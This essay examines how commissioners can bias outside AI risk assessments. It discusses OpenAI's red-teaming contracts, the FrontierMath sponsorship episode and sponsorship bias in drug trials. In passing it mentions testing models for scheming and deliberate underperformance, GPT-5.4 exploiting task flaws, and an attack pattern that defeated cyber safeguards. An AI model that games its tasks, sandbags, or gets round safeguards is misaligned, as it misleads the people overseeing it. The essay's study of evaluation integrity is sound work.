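# Can Procedural Design Protect Commissioned AI Risk Assessments from the Commissioner's Interests?

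## How a commissioner can shape an assessment without falsifying it

A commissioned AI risk assessment is a study of an AI system's risks that outsiders carry out at the request of a party with a stake in the result, or on terms agreed with that party. This party is the commissioner, usually the company that built the system. It pays for the study, grants the access the study requires, or both. The person or organisation that does the study is the assessor. Some assessors try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour (red-teaming). Others measure how much help a model gives with a cyberattack or a dangerous pathogen, question a panel of experts, or check whether the evidence in the company's own safety report supports its conclusions.

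The field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the specialist organisations employ a few hundred people who work full time on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. These organisations include private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

A commissioner that wants a mild verdict rarely needs anyone to lie. It makes decisions before, during and after the study that are each defensible on their own, and any of them can change the result.

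### Why companies order assessments, and why assessors depend on them

Companies commission outside assessments partly for expertise. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, describes assessors who check a company's own tests, test the model with their own methods, or supply skills the company lacks in areas such as biosecurity. Companies also want credibility. Brundage and colleagues expect a rigorous outside audit to persuade hesitant business customers and government agencies, and perhaps to serve as evidence in court. These motives can conflict, because a company seeking expertise wants to hear about flaws that a company seeking credibility would prefer did not exist.

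*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all provide for outside evaluation in their safety frameworks, with qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "when available and feasible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. An Illinois law of 2026, SB 315, requires large developers to have a third party audit their compliance every year, but the developer still hires the auditor.

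Assessors depend on the companies for money, among other things. Philanthropy has covered part of the cost so far, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and too small, and proposes that companies pay into a common fund. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from inside the company, though it has conceded that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

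An assessor funded entirely by donations still needs access to the model, and developers decide who may test a system before release and how deeply. Outsiders who test a system without an agreement have little protection. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for such work and that company policies often discouraged it.

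### Conflicts of interest on both sides

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin School memo, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) begin with who should pay for testing. AI companies stand to gain the most from advanced models, so arguably they should bear most of the cost. But a company that designs, runs or interprets tests of its own product has a reason to prefer lenient ones, especially where a regulator will rely on the results. Hiring an outside assessor does not remove the conflict of interest, because an assessor that depends on repeat business from the companies it tests has a reason to please them.

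Thurnherr and colleagues would decide test by test who should develop an evaluation, rather than give all the work to the state. Much of the expertise and data is in the private sector, specialised public capacity is slow to build, and a government institute that did everything could become a single point of failure once its budget shrank. They ask who is able to develop a given evaluation (skills, security clearance, access to the model, money), then who among those is independent enough for the stakes, and whether a public body would notice if the test were bad. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons may need classified information, so they assign it to government institutes. For a trial of whether a model helps people with information that is already public, they would fund outside developers and perhaps oblige companies to contribute as well.

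To address the dependence itself, they suggest a broker, a public body that would negotiate access on the assessors' behalf and see the contracts in the process. They also suggest that companies register their internal safety tests in advance, so that public bodies can tell which tests a company did and did not run. All of this is an argument from incentives. Measurements of sponsorship bias, the tendency of studies to favour whoever funds them, have to come from older fields such as drug research.

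### Where the result can move

Frontier companies largely decide what assessors examine, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how the results are read, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). This section discusses these decisions in the order they arise.

The first way a commissioner can shape an assessment is by setting its scope: which version of which system is assessed, and for which dangers. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments using companies' non-public information mostly cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and deception by the model, and that assessors examine the model far more often than the company behind it. Finding no problem with two of these risks does not show that the others are absent, but someone who reads only the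 headline may take the result as a verdict on the whole product.

A commissioner can shape an assessment by choosing who conducts it. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that missed the top grade at one agency took its securities to another. The choice can also skew a study less visibly, because a firm with excellent biologists and no security engineers will report honestly on biology but is poorly equipped to assess security risks.

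Many assessments work from a list, such as the risks experts rate, the answers they can choose or the behaviours red-teamers look for. Anything missing from the list goes unmeasured, and the final table doesn't show the omission.

The choice of method gives a commissioner room to shape the result. Somebody has to decide how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability, with how many attempts and which tools, and what score counts as alarming. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an assessor finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. A half-hearted search will therefore usually make a system look safer than it is.

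A commissioner can also shape an assessment by limiting the assessor's access. The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to provide only the minimum information necessary, to protect trade secrets and model weights. Brundage and colleagues describe test periods that rarely exceed a few weeks and often last only days, with access mostly through the interface that ordinary customers use. They also describe providers that switch to a weaker model under heavy load without telling the assessor. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding material.

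Analysing the results involves further choices about which runs to discard as faulty, which scores to average, and whether to lead with the typical case or the worst one. At publication, the commissioner may have editorial control, which is the power to approve, change, delay or block what the assessor publishes, or a narrower right of redaction, which covers only the removal of specified information. Some redaction is necessary, since a report on bioweapons should not teach readers how to make them. But the contracts are confidential and differ from case to case, so readers seldom know what powers the commissioner had. Tensions over publication arose soon after Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside their offices.

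The last decision, who gets the next assignment, influences all the earlier ones. Because access to future models depends on good relations, Brundage and colleagues write, assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could cost them that access. Several of these authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other assessors, so this is testimony from people in the position they describe, and it comes without a measurement. (Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat worked under a repeat-business pressure that researchers could put into figures.)

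Contract terms cannot easily remove the pressure that comes from an assessor's interest in future access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of assessors, rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings. Under AEF-1, the Forum's standard for single evaluations, assessors should have adequate access, computing power and time, and should control the scope, methods and presentation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard cannot deal with the use of future access to influence present work. This seems right, because a company can honour every term of the current contract and promise nothing more while the assessor is still thinking about the next contract.

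### Steering, selection and unconscious leaning

Deliberate steering is hard to prove. A manager might pick an assessor because their last report was lenient, or drop a test because the model would fail it.

The selection of experts can tilt an assessment in the same way even when nobody intends it. Experts who distrust a company turn down its invitations or its confidentiality terms, and staff recommend people they know. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors, with common social circles and similar ideas about which risks matter. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations, citing people who moved between AI companies, donors and assessors. Such overlap could bias findings, but it does not establish that any particular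 finding was biased. The direction of any bias is also unclear, since much of the money comes from donors whose stated concern is catastrophe. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* makes a similar point about survey respondents, arguing that "AI safety leaders" are selected for high concern, so their average is higher than that of experts in general.

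Assessors can also be biased without noticing. One who likes the company's engineers may stop probing a little early or read an ambiguous answer kindly. Kalkar and colleagues cite forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias. A declaration of interests covers only what the assessor knows about and admits, whereas a rule that takes the decision away from the interested party works whatever the motive.

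### Three rules and an invented example

Under the first rule, a separate selection panel chooses the experts or assessors instead of the commissioner. If the same panel also makes the next appointment, assessors have less reason to please the commissioner in the hope of being hired again. Kalkar and colleagues propose a strong version, in which a fund administrator collects fees from the companies and then selects, assigns and pays the assessors. Neither the companies nor the assessors take part in governing the administrator.

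An open option list lets participants add risks, answers or measures that the organisers did not include. This protects the list from the commissioner's interests. It also protects part of the assessment's scope, because the list helps determine what the assessment covers.

A fixed protocol protects an assessment's methods and analysis by specifying them, along with the questions and measures, before anyone knows the results. If the organisers register the protocol publicly, it is a preregistration. None of the three rules by itself gives an assessor access to a model or the right to publish, but a public protocol lets outsiders notice if the promised report never appears.

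Suppose a field has 100 qualified experts, and 50 of them consider a certain risk serious. A company commissioning an assessment shortlists 20 experts it knows, 6 of whom hold that view. Even if all 20 answer honestly, the headline figure will be 30%, whereas surveying the whole field would have given 50%.

If a separate panel draws 20 names at random from the 100, the sampling error no longer favours the company, and a larger sample would reduce it. In about 92% of draws of 20, between 7 and 13 people (35% to 65%) would call the risk serious. About one draw in 25 would still produce 6 or fewer. However, random selection cannot correct a biased list. If the company's definition of "qualified" excluded 20 of the 50 worried experts, a fair lottery would draw from 80 people, 30 of them worried, and on average about 38% of those drawn would call the risk serious.

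A fair draw of experts also doesn't help when the questionnaire omits the main risk. Suppose the model's main danger is that it helps intruders break into computer networks, but the questionnaire covers only offensive language, copyright and bad medical advice. Any 20 experts, or all 100, will rate those items and produce a mild report. If the option list is open, one of them can write in "network intrusion". But if the organisers never ask the other 19 to rate it, it ends up as one person's remark in an appendix.

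*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes content authority, the power to contribute tasks, data or languages, from framework authority, the power to decide what counts as harm, which metrics apply and how to analyse the results. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. An open option list gives contributors content authority but no framework authority.

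Now suppose the model is dangerous, and the assessor has five independent measures of the danger, each with a 10% chance of looking reassuring by luck. An assessor who commits to one measure beforehand will get a falsely reassuring result 10% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the five looks reassuring is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, and whoever is free to choose afterwards can report that one without giving a false number. With ten measures, the chance would be 65%. Real measures of a single model tend to be correlated, which lowers this chance, but any freedom to choose afterwards still makes a falsely reassuring report more likely.

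A fixed protocol prevents such choices but does not improve the measure, so a company can still write a weak test into it. A fixed protocol is also hard to combine with an open option list, because a risk added partway through cannot have been in the plan. Kalkar and colleagues would let assessors change the plan if they record and justify the changes, and would have the final report separate planned tests from exploratory ones.

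In the invented example we can see everything, including the worried experts whom nobody asked, but readers of a real assessment see only the 30%. So for any real case one has to ask which route of influence the rule closed, which stayed open, and what evidence supports those answers. The strongest evidence is a comparison of similar assessments with and without the rule, assigned by lottery. A published protocol that readers can compare with the final report is good evidence about the analysis, but not about the choice of assessor. A contract shows what powers a company held, but not whether it used them. The weakest evidence is a statement from either party that nobody interfered, because an assessor who favored the commissioner without noticing would sign it in good faith.

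## OpenAI's commissioned red-teaming and evaluation contracts

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. It chooses them and usually pays them, and they need its approval to publish anything about an unreleased model. None of the three rules binds OpenAI, although its red-teamers can often raise risks that it did not list.

### From GPT-4 to a standing network

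In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to probe GPT-4, which it released the following March. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. It chose the fields partly based on risks seen in earlier models, and selected people who had done research or had experience in them.

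OpenAI acknowledged that most testers had higher degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It wrote that its way of finding people probably favoured risks that are "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Nobody measured which way this selection effect moved the findings.

In the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers. They had each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work, and most said OpenAI paid them about $100 an hour, or $1,000 to $4,000 in total. A fee of that size seems unlikely to sway an established professor, though the chance to see the next model early might. Many of the testers called the company's safety work before the launch rigorous. Others wanted more, including Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing,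 "red team" member says* that this kind of testing had to go further.

The testers reported to OpenAI, which used their findings to retrain the model and then wrote the public account itself in a system card, the safety document a company publishes alongside a new model. OpenAI stated in the card that it had cherry-picked the examples to illustrate types of harm and that the red-teaming did not cover every risk. Such examples show that a harm occurred, but not how often the testers encountered it. OpenAI also arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources unaided. The card gives only a one-clause conclusion that GPT-4 probably could not yet do so.

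Later in 2023, OpenAI invited anyone to apply to its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts it could call on at any stage of development. OpenAI selected the members and then decided which of them would work on each project, in some cases for as little as five hours a year. It paid them for project work, usually under non-disclosure agreements, and warned that the work might stay confidential indefinitely. One selection criterion was "No conflicts of interest", but this cannot have covered the members' interest in being paid by OpenAI and called on again.

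The open call widened the pool of red-teamers, but OpenAI still chose among the applicants. For GPT-4o in 2024, it worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). OpenAI also hired specialist firms for GPT-4o, including Haize Labs. In a Sherwood News article, the firm's chief executive said the field needed testers "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest" and confirmed that OpenAI had paid his firm.

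*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a paper by OpenAI staff (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), describes how the company runs a red-teaming project. Internal teams usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the early test results and know what the developers expect of the model. OpenAI then chooses the participants, the model version and interface they use, and the format in which they record their findings. Afterwards, it combines the records and turns some of them into automated tests.

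Within these limits, testers have some freedom. In exploratory projects they often get open-ended instructions, and Ahmad and colleagues want them to help shape the questions. This is an informal open option list, and it has led to discoveries. Red-teamers working on GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI published the finding. Others found a type of request that got past DALL-E's filters for sexual content, and the company strengthened them before launch. These cases are good evidence that OpenAI wants to hear about flaws it can fix, but weaker evidence that it wants to hear about flaws that would delay a launch. The paper also lists "independent assessment" among the purposes of outside red-teaming, on the grounds that it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. But outsiders whom the company picks, instructs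 and pays can reduce such a conflict only in part.

### The forms of outside testing today

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red-teaming, which attacks particular safeguards, from three forms of what it calls third-party assessment.

In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation tests a model for a dangerous ability, largely using its own methods. For GPT-5, these organisations tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, scheme against its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model. Some received versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's written reasoning, which may reveal deliberate underperformance even when the answers look normal. This is much better access than most outside researchers get.

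A methodology review is narrower, because the assessor examines tests that OpenAI has already run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, the company trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Outsiders read the results over several weeks and recommended changes. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers can therefore see where the company overruled its reviewers, which they can't do from an ordinary system card. But the reviewers still depended on experiments that OpenAI had designed and run.

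In the third form, subject-matter experts try the model on problems from their own field and fill in surveys. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had biologists invent scenarios, try them on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and rate how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI chose the biologists, whose judgements make up the result.

OpenAI offers all these assessors payment, either in money or in free use of its models, and some decline it. The company states that no payment depends on the results. This rules out paying for favorable findings, but assessors who want future contracts still have a reason to please the company.

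OpenAI's bounty programmes, unlike its contracts, pay testers more for finding flaws, which removes the financial incentive to be lenient. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get the model past its safeguards on five biosafety questions. But OpenAI wrote the questions and vetted the entrants. OpenAI can announce whether anyone won, but a non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, finding and message, so the public can learn little from the entrants.

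### What assessors may publish

OpenAI attached excerpts from its contracts to the 2025 post. An assessor (the "Supplier" in the text) may use the results for research and non-commercial publication, but only after submitting them for "review and approval in writing". The outputs of a non-public model and any work the assessor bases on them are OpenAI's confidential information. The contract's terms are also confidential.

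OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts contain no list of grounds for refusal, no deadline for an answer and no means of appeal. An assessor who signs such a contract gives OpenAI editorial control, while the two stated purposes would require only that OpenAI be able to redact confidential material and correct errors.

The restriction partly remains after OpenAI releases the model, because "non-public" includes any version or snapshot that the public cannot use when the assessor wants to publish. Assessors often test early snapshots, many of which never become products. If one of them behaved badly and OpenAI released a later, better-behaved version, the assessor would still need permission to describe the earlier one. A milder excerpt, worded for researchers instead of suppliers, ends confidentiality after two years except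 for trade secrets, and requires no approval for academic work on the publicly released version.

These excerpts are consistent with OpenAI's answers to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The answers concern o3, which METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes tested before release. Evaluators could freely publish results from independent tests of the released model, but they needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from the testing period before release. For system cards, either the two sides agreed on excerpts or OpenAI wrote a summary and showed it to the evaluator, "with OpenAI having the final say".

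The Future of Life Institute also offered a stronger answer, which was that the company had committed in advance to reproduce an independent report without redactions. OpenAI did not select it. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI did, but it also selected weaker answers and would not name its evaluators. xAI had commissioned no such tests of the model it was asked about. OpenAI was more open than either company about who had tested its model, but it kept final control over what it published.

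Readers can check some of this work without relying on OpenAI's system cards. METR and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) published their own reports on GPT-5, and Apollo Research published one on o1, each after OpenAI reviewed it. The biology experts' ratings, however, appeared in the system cards, and OpenAI names no separate report by the experts. The Red Teaming Network's findings reach the public mainly through system cards and OpenAI's blog posts. Press interviews partly made up for this with GPT-4, as testers described its stereotyped answers and help with dangerous chemistry in their own words.

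In its report to the G7, OpenAI wrote that it includes outside findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". The company decides what is relevant, and outsiders cannot count the findings it leaves out. It may not be suppressing bad news, since the published reports contain plenty that is unflattering and none of these documents records a refusal to let an assessor publish. But a confidentiality agreement might prevent an assessor from reporting a refusal, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that no refusals occurred.

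### The 2026 playbook

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that every report state which of three claims it supports: that a model can do something when testers try hard to elicit it, that its safeguards withstand a given attack, or that it performs better or worse than another model under equal conditions. The report should also describe the "harness" (the tools, memory and control software through which the model works) and the budget of attempts and computing.

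These details can determine the result. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which ten times the computing budget raised performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, with scores still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI therefore wants such scores described as lower bounds. It now advises assessors on how to draw out a model's full ability and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent.

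Most of OpenAI's advice to its assessors works against a mild verdict, though it might look suspicious for a company to tell its examiners how to examine it. Stronger methods make a model look more capable and so more dangerous, although a capable model is also easier to sell. The advice on validity is harder to classify. OpenAI advises assessors to check whether the model cheated on a task, recognised the test, refused to answer, or had seen the questions before. When METR removed the successes that GPT-5.4 had obtained by exploiting flaws in the tasks, METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle fell from about 13 hours to about 6. The correction was reasonable, but someone had to decide after the event which successes to disqualify.

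In its playbook, OpenAI mainly asks assessors to disclose their choices afterwards rather than fix a protocol in advance. It mentions choosing harnesses "up front" only for comparisons between models, and it does not ask assessors to register anything publicly. Disclosure lets readers discount a result that depends on late choices, if the assessor also reports the alternatives. The playbook also has no rules on who selects assessors, pays them or approves their reports.

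A company can control the scope of a test even when the test is thorough. When the British institute evaluated GPT-5.5, it found one attack pattern that defeated the safeguards on every malicious cyber request in the test, a serious result that OpenAI repeats in the playbook. OpenAI had supplied the requests, which doesn't make the finding less serious. But if the safeguards had held, the result would have been reassuring only about the kinds of request OpenAI had thought to supply.

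### Skill, security and speed

OpenAI has practical reasons for running outside testing itself. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment or experience to retrain a large model to test the worst case, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review the gpt-oss experiments rather than repeat them. Some tests require a model without safeguards, which could help attackers if it leaked. Time is also short. In its answer to the survey, OpenAI said the longest continuous access any evaluator had to o3 before release was between two and three weeks.

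The shortage of skilled people would limit a separate panel in the same way that it limits the company, since both would choose from the same small pool. Security justifies vetting the people chosen, removing dangerous details from a report, and perhaps a veto that the company has to explain to the panel. It doesn't justify a general right to approve the assessor's conclusions. OpenAI already gives sensitive access to people it did not pick, since the UK AI Security Institute hires its own staff.

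OpenAI created the Red Teaming Network so that it would not have to run a new selection before every major launch. A panel could also keep a list of vetted experts, so speed is a weaker reason than it seems for OpenAI to choose the testers itself.

The company's knowledge of its own model is much harder to replace. Suppose a new model has improved sharply at planning laboratory work and hardly at all at writing malicious code. A panel that doesn't know this may send mostly security engineers, and a two-week test would leave little time to correct the mistake. Someone at the company would have to brief the panel, and the briefing would influence whom it chose. The panel could limit this influence by reserving some places for specialists the company did not ask for. That would waste some effort, which seems acceptable when the verdict is supposed to reassure the public. The case for letting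 the company choose the testers is stronger when the testing is a private search for bugs before launch.

### FrontierMath and the undisclosed sponsor

The sponsor was known in all the arrangements described so far. But when OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath test in 2024, the test's readers and many of its contributors did not know that OpenAI was involved. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, built it with the help of more than 60 mathematicians and announced it in November. On 20 December OpenAI presented its model o3 with a score of just over 25%, where earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). In a new version of its paper released the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support but did not mention that OpenAI had access to the problems.

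The rest came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that contributors had worked on the problems without knowing who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

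Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the scores without asking OpenAI, but it needed written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before o3 launched.

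The two accounts differ on what Epoch AI could have told the mathematicians. In the later one, Epoch said that the contract had never prevented it from telling them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The accounts are compatible if Epoch was free to mention a company but not to name it, and Besiroglu did say that some contributors had heard this much. On that reading, the contract explains why nobody heard OpenAI's name, but Epoch was responsible for not telling every contributor that a company was paying.

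The held-out problems caused further confusion. Besiroglu's comment gave the impression that a set unseen by OpenAI already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that the team was still developing it. Glazer believed that the o3 score was honest, though The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test. It then emerged that OpenAI would see the text of the held-out problems. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected because he wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance.

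OpenAI had only verbally promised not to train its models on the problems. Several commenters under the LessWrong post pointed out that, even without training on the problems, a company that can run a private test whenever it likes can compare dozens of experimental models on it and keep whichever changes raise the score.

Epoch later published figures that bear on whether the access inflated OpenAI's scores, though for newer models than o3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions but had not seen the other 20, which allowed the kind of test Romer had asked for. The model solved 55% of the unseen problems and 25% of the others. Epoch found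 neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems, including five of the unseen ones (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*).

There is no sign of a large advantage from access, but the samples are small. The smaller group has only 53 problems, so the ten-point gap in the easier tiers has a margin of error of about fifteen points either way. The figures are consistent with anything from no benefit to a considerable one. They also do not show whether the o3 score of December 2024 was sound.

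Many of the problems also contained errors, which the held-out problems could not reveal. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, followed in June. It addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 repaired and 12 removed. Nothing suggests that the sponsor contributed to the errors. Secrecy may have delayed their discovery, since hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could look at the problems.

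Epoch AI has kept working for OpenAI. Its published client list includes a 2026 audit of the FrontierMath data for OpenAI, as well as work for Google DeepMind and xAI. Most of its money comes from donors, including a $22.7 million grant in October 2026, so it could probably afford to lose any one of these clients. It now commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access, and says it asks whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting a project. The 2024 contract already let Epoch publish scores, but it did not let Epoch say who had paid and who held the answers, which readers needed to know to judge the scores.

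FrontierMath measured mathematical ability, so OpenAI gained from a high score, whereas the commissioner of a risk assessment usually gains from a low one, as when a model is tested for help with bioweapons. The commissioner's access to the test is a problem in both cases. FrontierMath's fixed questions and answers stopped Epoch from adjusting the test to suit a result, but OpenAI held most of the questions and most of the answers. A company that held the questions of a bioweapons test could train its model to refuse those questions, which would improve its score even if the model still answered similar ones.

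## Drug trials: what fixed protocols did to sponsorship bias

Pharmaceutical companies have paid for tests of their own products for decades, and researchers have compared thousands of those tests with tests funded by others. AI assessment has no such record yet. Drug trials also offer the longest experience with fixed protocols, because many major medical journals have refused since 2005 to publish trials that were not registered in advance.

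In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparator, which may be a placebo or a rival treatment, and compare the groups on chosen outcomes, such as deaths or a symptom score. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that industry funds 70% of clinical trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. The company that funds a trial is its commissioner and has a strong interest in a result that favours the drug.

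### The size of the gap

The standard measurement of sponsorship bias comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

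Lundh and colleagues reported risk ratios, which here divide the share of sponsored studies with a favourable result by the share of independently funded studies with one, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For results that favoured the sponsor's product, the ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. For favourable conclusions, meaning what the authors wrote about their results, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Sponsored studies were also less likely to have conclusions that agreed with their results.

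These figures have been stable. AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* reports that an earlier version of the review, with 48 papers, put the ratio for favourable results at 1.24. The current guideline for writing trial protocols, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, still relies on the 2017 review. But the figures mainly concern whether a product works. Only four papers compared findings about harm, and their interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to show whether sponsorship affected those findings. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the evidence to AI, where assessors mostly look for harm.

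Lundh and colleagues also checked for the standard signs of a badly run trial, including faulty randomisation, doctors who could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, patients who dropped out, and outcomes missing from the report. Sponsored studies did no worse than the others on any of these, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors unaware of who is taking what. They would therefore have scored at least as highly on the usual quality checklist, and their more favourable results could not be explained by flaws of the kind it covers.

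### How a sound trial can favour its sponsor

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues looked for the explanation in trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs directly with each other. Two physicians read the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, with the drug names and doses removed, and rated which drug came out ahead. They rated the sponsor's drug ahead in 27. As the title suggests, trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions depending on who had paid for them.

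Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for choices that might have helped the sponsor, and dose was the clearest. By the mid-1990s, studies had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses brought more side effects without working better. Some later trials still allowed up to 12 milligrams, and some left out the 4-milligram dose. Risperidone's own manufacturer used 2 to 6 milligrams in some of its trials, while competitors consistently gave more. With olanzapine, several trials set the dose too low, capping it at 15 milligrams when 20 was the most effective dose.

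The choice of patients can have a similar effect. Several newer drugs were compared with risperidone after it had been on sale for more than five years, and trial reports seldom specified whether the trials had excluded patients whom risperidone had already failed to help. Including these patients would put risperidone at a disadvantage.

A sponsor can also choose an outcome on which it already expects its drug to do better. If the drug causes little weight gain, the sponsor can run a trial that compares weight gain on it with weight gain on a drug known to cause a lot. Or it can try to show only that its drug is about as good as a rival, and define "about as good" loosely. In two of the trials, a drug could count as about as good with just over 60% of the rival's effect.

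The type of comparator also matters. *Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a study of registered trials, found positive results in 8 of the 23 trials that compared a treatment with another active treatment, and in 66 of the 84 that used a placebo or no control group. The two sets of trials tested different treatments, so the comparator may not explain the whole difference. Still, it is easier to beat a placebo than a working drug, even in a trial with no flaws.

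Heres and colleagues could not prove that any of these choices changed a result, because nobody had rerun the trials without them. They considered most of the problems subtle and did not accuse the sponsors of deliberately misleading anyone. Each choice was also visible in a published report, at least to a reader who knew the right dose of risperidone.

### The case for the sponsors

Companies' choice of which drugs to test could also explain the gap. Before a company spends tens of millions of dollars on a late-stage trial, it sees the results of smaller ones and drops drugs that look weak. Its trials should therefore succeed more often than those of a university testing a drug less likely to work, even if both are honest.

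Company trials are also often better run. Heres and colleagues praised them for their central randomisation, regular audits and careful data handling. Nine of the trials they collected had no company funding. These had between 9 and 113 patients per group, and many trials without company funding are too small to detect a real difference between two drugs.

Some of the contradictory results were also correct. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 trials with 13,558 participants. On symptom scores, olanzapine did better than risperidone and risperidone did better than quetiapine, which supported two of the three claims in Heres and colleagues' title. Olanzapine also did better than quetiapine, which contradicted the third.

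To separate bias from sponsors' skill at choosing which treatments to test, researchers have to compare trials of the same treatment. The gap in positive results between industry-funded and other trials often shrinks when they do. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found a positive main result in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of the others. Among trials with the same type of comparator, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant, but only 37 trials lacked industry funding, so the study could have missed a moderate bias.

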